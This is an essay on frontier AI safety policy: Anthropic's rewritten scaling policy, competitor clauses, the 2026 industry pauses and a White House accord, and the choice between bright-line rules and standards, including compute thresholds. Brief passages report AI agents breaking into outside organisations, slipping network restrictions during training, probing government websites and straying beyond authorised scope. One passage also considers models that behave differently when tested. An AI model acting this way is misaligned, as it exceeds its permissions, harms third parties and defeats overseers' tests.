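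Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most for models that could automate much of AI research. For these, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, full logs of its important development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and published reports on the risks. It recommends that the industry go much further, with every developer able to argue strongly that using or stealing its model would not make even people backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require roughly the fourth level on a security scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

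Anthropic also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's goals for safety work, which it describes as public goals it will grade itself on rather than "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from its released models and from some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report.

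According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised that, whatever its competitors do, it would maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons. They say it gave up promises about the future, including the pause, the stronger security needed to keep model weights from hostile states, and the practice of specifying safeguards two levels ahead.

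They also point out that Anthropic reversed its starting point. Its old policy started with demanding safeguards for future models and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the stronger safeguards and is now a reason not to add them.

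Under the new policy, Anthropic could therefore publish a report calling the risk unacceptably high and then release the model anyway, which would have broken the old promise. Williams and Freund think such a report would attract much less attention than a pause and do less to bring about the collective action Anthropic wants. But they consider the reports valuable because no other frontier developer had explained in a structured way why it was going ahead.

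### What the competitor clauses require

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on other companies. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic uses the term for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
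|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
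| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which it could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises do not cover the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. It would be equally free to go ahead if both rivals had excellent safeguards but one kept them secret, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence of them. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

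The clause on careful competitors could still do some good in a stag hunt, where it gives rivals a reason to show Anthropic their safeguards, since Anthropic would then have to match them. An outside inspector could supply the evidence. But a single frontier developer that refused inspection would release Anthropic from the promise.

Later versions are a little firmer in tone. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed situations, but still does not require it to pause. Oversight did become stricter. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

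OpenAI adopted a competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The trigger is narrower than Anthropic's in 2024 because a rival must have released the system, not just be on course to build it. Outsiders can see a release but will find it much harder to tell whether two companies' safeguards are comparable, which OpenAI decides itself.

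Anthropic had not used its 2024 clause when it rewrote the policy. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the clause, but decided against it. So the clause did not directly lower any safeguards, but Anthropic had accepted the reasoning behind it sixteen months before dropping the pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that it could not sensibly have kept its old promises. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that its models would pass the next thresholds within two years, which would have required it to protect their weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.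 He also believed that the threat of a pause had distorted the company's judgement of whether a model had reached a threshold.

He says he never expected companies to pause voluntarily on a large scale. He wanted the policies to push companies towards better safeguards and give legislators something to build on. This is consistent with his 2024 primer, in which he proposed the escape clause. But he also described delay there as part of the meaning of an if-then commitment, and he has since said he wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of a one-sided promise.

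Williams and Freund came to a similar conclusion after a "rather negative" first reaction. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Instead, it dropped the promise and said why. They prefer this option because a promise that a company will not keep gives false comfort.

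Their reasoning depends on Anthropic having had no better choice, but they suggest better choices themselves. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability level. Neither would have cost much or depended on competitors. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation than it had by then.

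The critics mainly object to what Anthropic let people believe. One recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Others say that people relied on the promise when choosing jobs. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples, though he thinks the complaint is probably partly true. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the commitment to pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

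Anthropic did not break any rule in its own policy. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and since 2024 it had warned that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival. But in version 2.1 that warning was in footnote 17, while the opening described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read the opening and then joined the company or defended it in public has reason to feel misled. For legislators, it matters more that the company could withdraw its central promise without anyone else's consent.

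Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to drop their own promises without adopting the new reports. The first company to give up a promise takes most of the criticism, so others may find it easier to follow.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work more than once in 2026, so competition does not make restraint impossible. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

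A second pause followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training of its most capable models and in their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

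OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what a safety framework is meant to ensure, since it gave up a planned release because of a test result. Both earlier pauses had followed incidents, and OpenAI was under public scrutiny for those incidents when it shelved Astra, so the decision does not show what it would have done with the same result without that scrutiny.

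At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It then halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* on Anthropic's best-known delay, which came later. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the report. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. The company also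 moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which Dario Amodei announced a six-week pause in pretraining. Amodei wrote that the pause was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible fear of one. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would give up nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

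Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September.

The sceptical techtrenches.dev article *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original date and will not see the training start. Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough and which research is exempt from the 14-day bar as safety work. Embedded evaluators might eventually answer these objections, but only if they can report what they find.

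The same writer does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so a law that has nothing to do with AI safety gives outsiders better grounds for believing in this voluntary delay.

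The cost of the delay is harder to establish. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept selling new models while postponing future ones. techtrenches.dev notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

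An earlier delay by Anthropic that year was longer and probably more expensive. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage around the time it removed the promise to pause from its policy, and it acted more cautiously than its commitments required, at least for a while.

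The November delay also went beyond the policy. The competitor clauses would have required it only if Anthropic had a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors could show that theirs were safe. Amodei describes a close race. The delay supports his claim that companies can choose restraint under competition, but Anthropic could have skipped it, or can end it early, without breaking any commitment in the policy.

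### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei describes it as a call for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

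It is an important improvement on the promises of 2023 because an auditor could check whether the companies keep their word. Nobody had that job then. xAI's signature also matters because xAI was absent from the employees' letter in July.

Audits make it harder for a company to ignore a commitment secretly, but they do little to stop it from changing the commitment openly, because an auditor can hold a company only to the rules that apply at the time. An auditor examining Anthropic in January 2026 would have asked whether the company was ready to pause. In March, the auditor would have asked whether it had published its roadmap and its Risk Report. Anthropic could have passed both audits.

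### Why the commitments changed

In the policy, Anthropic emphasised competition as a reason for the rewrite. Karnofsky, writing for himself, said the main reason was to correct design flaws, and that he would have liked to do it much sooner. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for the law. Writing the old promises into law would have made things worse if they were bad rules, but a law that applied to every company might have saved them if they were good rules that competition made too hard for one company to follow alone.

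Without competitors, Anthropic would probably still have tested less often and dropped the safety margin, because it found those rules unworkable for reasons unrelated to competition. Its change to the pause commitment does depend on competitors. In the competitor clauses, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk, provided that no other company is close behind. It evidently still thinks a pause can be the right response to danger, but no longer accepts the disadvantage of pausing while others continue. Competition, or the expectation of it, is therefore a necessary part of the explanation for this change, which is the most important one.

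Government inaction also contributed. Anthropic's leaders had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation, and Karnofsky wrote in February that sufficient regulation did not look likely. If he had expected a law within a year, the company would have had more reason to keep its promise until the law took effect. Government pressure had helped spread safety frameworks in 2024 and may have helped produce the accord, but it did not stop a company from rewriting its promises in either case.

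The pauses show that competition leaves companies some room for caution. The best-documented ones lasted between two weeks and about four months, and several followed accidents that had already become public or soon would. Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 are better evidence of foresight, since both companies acted before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. But no company has yet publicly faced the hardest case, in which its own tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the safeguards will take a year or more to build, and a less careful rival is a few months behind.

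## Fixed rules and flexible standards

A legislature could handle that hardest case with either a bright-line rule or a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats timing as the main difference between the two. Officials settle most of a rule's content before anyone acts and most of a standard's content afterwards.

### What each form costs

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that the wish to keep costs down largely explains why some laws are precise and others general. The costs they counted included the expense of writing laws and settling disputes, the harm that a badly drawn law lets through, and the useful activity it prevents.

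Kaplow argues that a rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the problem and settle the details beforehand, but this extra cost arises only once. A standard costs more every time someone uses it, because each company must pay advisers to predict what a court will require, and the court must then settle the details that the legislature left open.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply. The two cost the same over ten cases. Over three cases, the standard costs $4 million and the rule $10.3 million. Over a hundred, the standard costs $101 million and the rule $20 million. If every case is different, lawmakers writing a rule must also study many situations that may never arise. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and uniform,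 such as speeding, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

A handful of companies release fairly few frontier AI models, and each model differs from the last, which seems to favor standards. But a developer has to work out what the law requires far more often than it releases a model. For instance, it must decide whether staff may use a new model internally and whether an improved version needs fresh tests. These decisions resemble each other more than the models do, so a rule about when to test may be worth the effort of writing even if a rule about what counts as dangerous is not.

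Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because it costs them less to find out what a rule requires before they act. That matters less for a company with a large legal department, but even good lawyers cannot say what courts consider reasonable care for a frontier model if no court has ruled on it. In older fields, judges gradually turn a standard into something like a set of rules by following earlier decisions. Frontier AI would produce few such decisions, and a judgment three years after a release would probably concern a model the company had already replaced.

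### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases that don't need regulating, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. For example, a ban on releasing any model that scores above a fixed mark on a set of biology questions might block a medical tutor that only vetted hospitals can use. It might also allow a model that does badly on the questions but is very good at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The second error, under-inclusion, could be much worse.

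Legislators can reduce both errors by adding detail, such as an exemption for the hospitals and a second test for laboratory work. Kaplow therefore separates the question of how complex a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so it is unfair to compare a simple rule with a standard that a wise judge applies to every relevant fact. Detail costs money, but Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people may devise schemes to get around simple laws. A developer might split one model into two that each score just below the mark.

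### Who applies the standard

The results of a flexible standard depend on who applies it, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Under a fixed rule, the regulator stops 8 of the dangerous models and 12 of the 90 safe ones. An impartial judge applying a standard stops 9 dangerous models and 5 safe ones. A developer applying the same standard to itself, under commercial pressure, stops 4 dangerous models and 1 safe one.

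To compare these results, we count each safe model wrongly stopped as a loss of 1. The loss from a dangerous model released by mistake is harder to settle, so the table gives results for values of 1, 10 and 100.

| | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped | Total cost if a dangerous release counts as 1 | As 10 | As 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2 | 12 | 14 | 32 | 212 |
| Standard, impartial judge | 1 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 105 |
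| Standard, developer judging itself | 6 | 1 | 7 | 61 | 601 |

The impartial judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than the rule, so the judge does better however harmful each kind is. Compared with the rule, the developer releases four more dangerous models but stops eleven fewer safe ones, so the rule is better than the developer's judgement only if a dangerous release does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a needless delay. Nearly everyone would put the ratio far higher for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it could well be lower for one that might write slightly misleading advertisements, and the developer's own judgement would then be good enough.

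Real regulators fall somewhere between the judge and the developer. Suppose a regulator is impartial in some cases and as lenient as the developer in the rest. If a dangerous release counts as 10, the regulator must be impartial about 63 per cent of the time for the standard to do better than the rule. If it counts as 100, the threshold is about 78 per cent, and it never goes above 80 per cent however bad the danger is. With these numbers, a legislature that expects a reasonably independent regulator should choose the standard, even for catastrophic risks. It should choose the rule if it expects developers to judge themselves or to have great influence over the regulator.

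All this assumes the line is in a sensible place. If the rule stopped only 4 dangerous models and still blocked 12 safe ones, it would be worse than the developer's own judgement, however the two kinds of error were weighed.

### The commitment argument

The developer in the example could let six dangerous models through even if it were honest. It makes its promise when the dangerous model is still hypothetical and it has nothing to lose by delaying. By the time it has to decide whether the promise applies, the model is finished, a rival may release one within weeks, and the test results are unclear. Suppose its experts estimate a 5 to 15 per cent chance that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Under a duty of reasonable care, somebody has to decide whether that risk is too high, and the people deciding know what they would lose by delaying.

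Supporters of bright-line rules argue that commercial pressure affects companies' decisions about whether to release a model, so the law should make some of those decisions for them. If the law bars release after a specified test result, managers have nothing left to decide once that result is in. They can tell investors that they have no choice, and can expect their rivals to be bound in the same way. Even a company that trusts itself can benefit from giving up the choice in advance, because other companies may not trust it.

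Psychology gives some support to fixed rules. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) considers how biases in judgement affect the choice between rules and standards. One is self-serving bias, the tendency to see what is fair or reasonable in a way that suits oneself, which could lead a safety team to conclude sincerely that its employer had taken reasonable care. Another is hindsight bias, which makes an accident seem more foreseeable once it has happened, so a court might condemn precautions that were reasonable at the time. Fear of such a court might make developers more careful, but it would have less effect on a company that could not pay for all the harm of a catastrophe, because the company would lose less than its victims.

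A flexible standard also lets a developer exploit information that only it has. If the law requires safeguards that are reasonable given their cost, the developer can exaggerate the cost, and a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise. A fixed requirement applies whatever the safeguards cost, so the regulator does not need to know the cost to enforce it.

But a rule removes discretion only over the decisions it covers. If a score above 70 bars release, someone still has to choose how long to test the model and how hard to try to draw out its abilities, and a developer that wants to release the model can cut back on both. Heavier consequences increase the temptation to do so, as Karnofsky thought the threat of a pause had at Anthropic. The commitment argument therefore works best when people outside the company run the test, or when the rule depends on something that takes little skill to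 measure, such as a date.

The same argument applies to governments. A regulator with a general power to approve models will face pressure from ministers who worry about losing an industry to another country. A fixed limit in a statute protects the regulator from some of that pressure, since the legislature would have to vote in public to change it.

### The flexibility objection

Critics of fixed rules answer that discretion lets a company correct mistakes as well as give way to pressure, and that legislators know too little about frontier AI to remove that discretion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make this case in detail in *From Principles to Rules*, where "principles" means roughly what lawyers call standards. They think regulators should write a highly specific rule only if they understand the risk and know which behaviour would reduce it, and they believed that neither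 was true of most dangers from frontier AI at the time. They gave the example of testing for dangerous capabilities, which companies' safety policies relied on even though nobody had established best practices for it.

A rule written without understanding the risks can miss the real danger or burden harmless work. For example, if a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into law, it would have required every developer to keep the fixed safety margin that Anthropic soon dropped because nobody could measure it.

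Safeguards also change quickly. Anthropic has revised its policy about once every four months, and several of the changes would have been necessary even if the policy's author had cared only about the public interest. In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi formally model how specific laws should be, given the volume of litigation and the rate at which laws become obsolete. Writing a detailed law is more worthwhile when it will apply to many cases, and less worthwhile when it will soon be out of date. Frontier AI has few cases and its rules become outdated quickly, so both factors favor less detailed laws.

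In the invented example, the rule becomes much harder to justify if it goes out of date. Suppose that after two years of technical change it stops only 5 of the 10 dangerous models, but still stops 12 of the safe ones. For the rule to do better than the developer's own judgement, a dangerous release must now do more than 11 times as much harm as a needless delay, up from 2.75 times.

Governments often keep bad rules for years after people have noticed the faults. Legislators have other business, officials fear blame if they relax a rule and an accident follows, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer that newcomers pay too. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, which failed to prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to Schuett and colleagues, the regulators moved towards a less prescriptive approach only from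 the 1990s. They also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because the military had developed the technology and the government at first knew more about it than the industry did.

Even a sound rule can draw attention away from dangers it does not cover. A safety team has limited time, and if the law lists five tests, managers will want those done first. An employee who suspects a danger the tests miss may struggle to get staff or computing time to investigate it. The company also gains little under the law by inventing a better safeguard than the one listed. In the worst case, a company defeats the purpose of the rule while appearing to satisfy it. Volkswagen did this when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

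This last part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because developers can also game a standard. A developer that wants to do little can write a long document explaining why very little is reasonable. Schuett and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether developers' poor incentives favor rules or principles. Companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may need rules, but they may also treat the rules as boxes to tick. The rest of the objection is strong, and rules need some way to adapt in order to meet it.

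### Ways to keep a rule from going out of date

The simplest remedy for a mistaken rule is an expiry date, so that the rule lapses after, say, two years unless the legislature renews it. But two years is a long time in this field; Anthropic revised its policy five or six times in about that period. With a shorter term, a developer whose model breaks the rule could wait for it to lapse, and its rivals, expecting this, would prepare to do the same. A good rule would also lapse whenever the legislature was deadlocked. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force until it is replaced avoids both problems, but a bad rule could then persist. Legislators could choose for each rule, using expiry where needless delay is the main worry and review where the harm could be irreversible.

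The legislature could also write the duty into a statute and let an agency update the details. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes longest to change. Voluntary technical standards can also be slow if many parties have to agree on them, and the speed of agencies varies between countries. American federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year, too slow to keep a list of tests current. The legislature could let the agency tighten a requirement immediately and consult afterwards, but require full consultation before it loosened one. This would suit fast progress better, but would keep some rules too strict for too long. The agency would also need experts who could tell when a requirement was out of date, and companies would have a reason to lobby it because it could change the details.

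A third remedy is to prescribe the result and let the company choose how to reach it. Car makers must show that their vehicles protect people in a crash, but they can design the vehicles as they like. An AI law might require that a team of outside experts, given 200 hours, fail to get useful help from the model with any biological weapon on a list. Schuett and colleagues classify crash-test requirements as principles because they leave the method open. But a requirement with a fixed pass mark is also a bright-line rule, because the test result shows whether the company has complied. Many of their objections to prescribing methods therefore do not apply to prescribing results.

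Such a rule works well with new safeguards, because a company can adopt one the day it is invented, but less well when the models change. The forces in a collision stay the same, so a crash test keeps its meaning, but a fixed set of biology questions may become useless within months if every new model answers all of them. A test that uses live experts lasts longer because they can bring the latest methods of attack. It could still fail as the emissions test did, since a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may pass without anyone at the company intending to cheat.

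Finally, the legislature could set a few fixed rules for the clearest cases and leave everything else to a general duty of care. In the invented example, suppose a narrower rule stops the 5 most obviously dangerous models and 1 safe one. The developer then judges the rest and, as before, spots four in ten of the dangerous ones, which is 2 of the remaining 5, while stopping 1 more safe model. Together they let through 3 dangerous models and stop 2 safe ones. This is better than the broad rule unless a dangerous release does more than 10 times as much harm as a needless delay, and better than relying on the developer alone in nearly every case. Assuming that the developer still spots four in ten is generous, because the danger of the remaining models is harder to see. An independent regulator would probably do better.

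This remedy copes best with rapid progress, provided that the fixed rules cover things that change slowly. A ban on releasing a model before outside testers have finished their work can stay the same even if the tests change completely. A requirement to give the public 90 days' notice before weakening a safety framework can also stay the same. The notice rule would have given customers, staff and legislators time to object before Anthropic removed its promise to pause, though it would not by itself have prevented the removal.

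The speed of the field affects even calendar limits. If progress becomes twice as fast, a 90-day wait delays twice as much of it. Companies then lose more by waiting and are more tempted to avoid it, just as the extra time for safety work becomes more valuable.

### When AI rules should harden

Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin with principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level. Developers would not be left to interpret these vague duties alone, because regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how companies applied them. They suggested that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They also wanted governments to build expertise urgently and to make the law more specific as good practices emerged. Some requirements could be precise from the start, including the categories of information that developers must report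 about their models.

Their advice rested on seven assumptions. They thought the risks were poorly understood, safety practices were immature, and developers were best placed to improve those practices but had incentives that were out of line with the public interest. They also thought that regulators lacked knowledge but could judge a company's practices more easily than prescribe them, and that the companies could cope with legal uncertainty. They would consider a more rule-based approach if adequate safeguards existed and policymakers could put them into words, if universities or others could develop safeguards about as well as the companies, or if legal certainty became a priority.

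Practices have converged somewhat since July 2024, and nearly all the companies that METR compared list both safeguards against misuse and protections for model weights. Lawmakers could now require every frontier developer to have such measures without guessing, although they might still have to guess at the details. Developers' poor incentives were partly a prediction in 2024, but they are easier to document now that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted competitor clauses and Anthropic has ended its promise to pause.

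That last change exposes a weakness in the proposal. Schuett and colleagues suggested that a developer could meet a general duty by adopting a high-quality policy of the kind Anthropic pioneered. If the company can rewrite that policy, the duty constrains it only to the extent that a regulator can and will reject the new version. The plan depended on close oversight, which has grown slowly. Anthropic's embedded evaluators resemble the proposed in-office regulators, but they are not public officials, and no law requires them or the auditors promised in the White House accord. Without a capable regulator, a developer subject to a principle largely judges its own compliance, as in the invented example, and a cruder rule becomes more attractive.

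Other assumptions have held up better. The science of testing still lags behind the models. In February 2026, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. Developers still have the best access to their own systems and probably know the most about how to make them safe. These are good reasons to keep the choice of safeguards open.

Legislators now have enough experience to write firm rules on whether a developer must test before release, who may see the results, and how it may change its own commitments. They have much less basis for setting the exact level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, and competitive pressure is strongest on that decision.

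## What could trigger a rule

Regulators cannot observe danger directly, so a fixed rule has to depend on something they can check. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, the model's measured abilities, and what the company does with the model.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with fractional parts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion FLOP a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A developer would have to run about 53,000 of these chips at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

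The two best-known thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. The American threshold was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no company had officially reported a model that large. The EU wanted to cover the most advanced models already in use. Its threshold fell between the estimates for GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (3.9 × 10²⁴) listed in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024).

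Neither threshold was set at a level of compute where anyone had found that models become dangerous. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American one arbitrary, and Heim and Koessler accept that the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain. They also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, frontier developers cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 20 months.

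Compute is still attractive as a trigger because regulators can learn about it early. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so it can estimate its total compute before training starts. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, therefore says a company should notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Outsiders can check the figure too. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that cloud companies bill for chips by the hour and can easily work out a customer's total. This check isn't available when a developer owns its data centres.

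The main weakness of a compute threshold is that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are not public. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on the later stages. From about September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. A threshold set between the compute levels of the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

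Epoch AI expects later models to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may be an exception. But it thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model partly because it faced pressure from rivals and a larger one would have taken too long. Competition can therefore push a company towards methods that a compute threshold misses, even if the company isn't trying to avoid the law.

The example also shows how much it matters which compute regulators count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later training usually added about 1 per cent. That advice is now outdated. The AI Act's recitals also count later training and the generation of artificial training data. Epoch AI raises a harder case, in which a large model generates the training data for a small one. It is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

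*Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways, from Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer could stay below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and giving the finished model more computing time for each answer. Computing done after training is called inference, and none of the regimes the paper compares attaches a duty to it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that this gap may matter less if dangerous amounts of inference require large computing clusters that governments already monitor.

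Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who avoids a threshold by using the same methods with less compute will get a weaker model. They would also use compute only as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be examined.

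The EU's threshold already works partly as a filter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not create such a risk. This is fairer to developers of large but weak models, but it means arguing about a model's capabilities instead of a number.

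### Company size and spending

A revenue threshold needs no new method of measurement, because companies already calculate their revenue and auditors and tax authorities already check it. California's frontier AI law puts its heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding those duties by splitting itself up.

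Legislators set the revenue threshold through bargaining. Analyses by California State Assembly committee staff show that they first added a $100 million test to spare smaller start-ups, then raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply, but it is a weak indicator of which models are dangerous.

A revenue threshold also takes effect late if it counts the previous year's revenue. A start-up could raise $5 billion and train a frontier model in its first year, before it has any revenue to count. Christopher Painter, METR's policy director, said that some companies had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees (Painter, 2025, in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*). The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one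 day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Spending can identify a rich start-up sooner. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative published by the California Attorney General, lists several measures of size, including more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than $500 million a year spent on AI research. But companies have some choice over what they classify as AI research. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have priced a developer's fine-tuning at average market rates for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This wording would have given the regulated company some discretion in applying a numerical rule.

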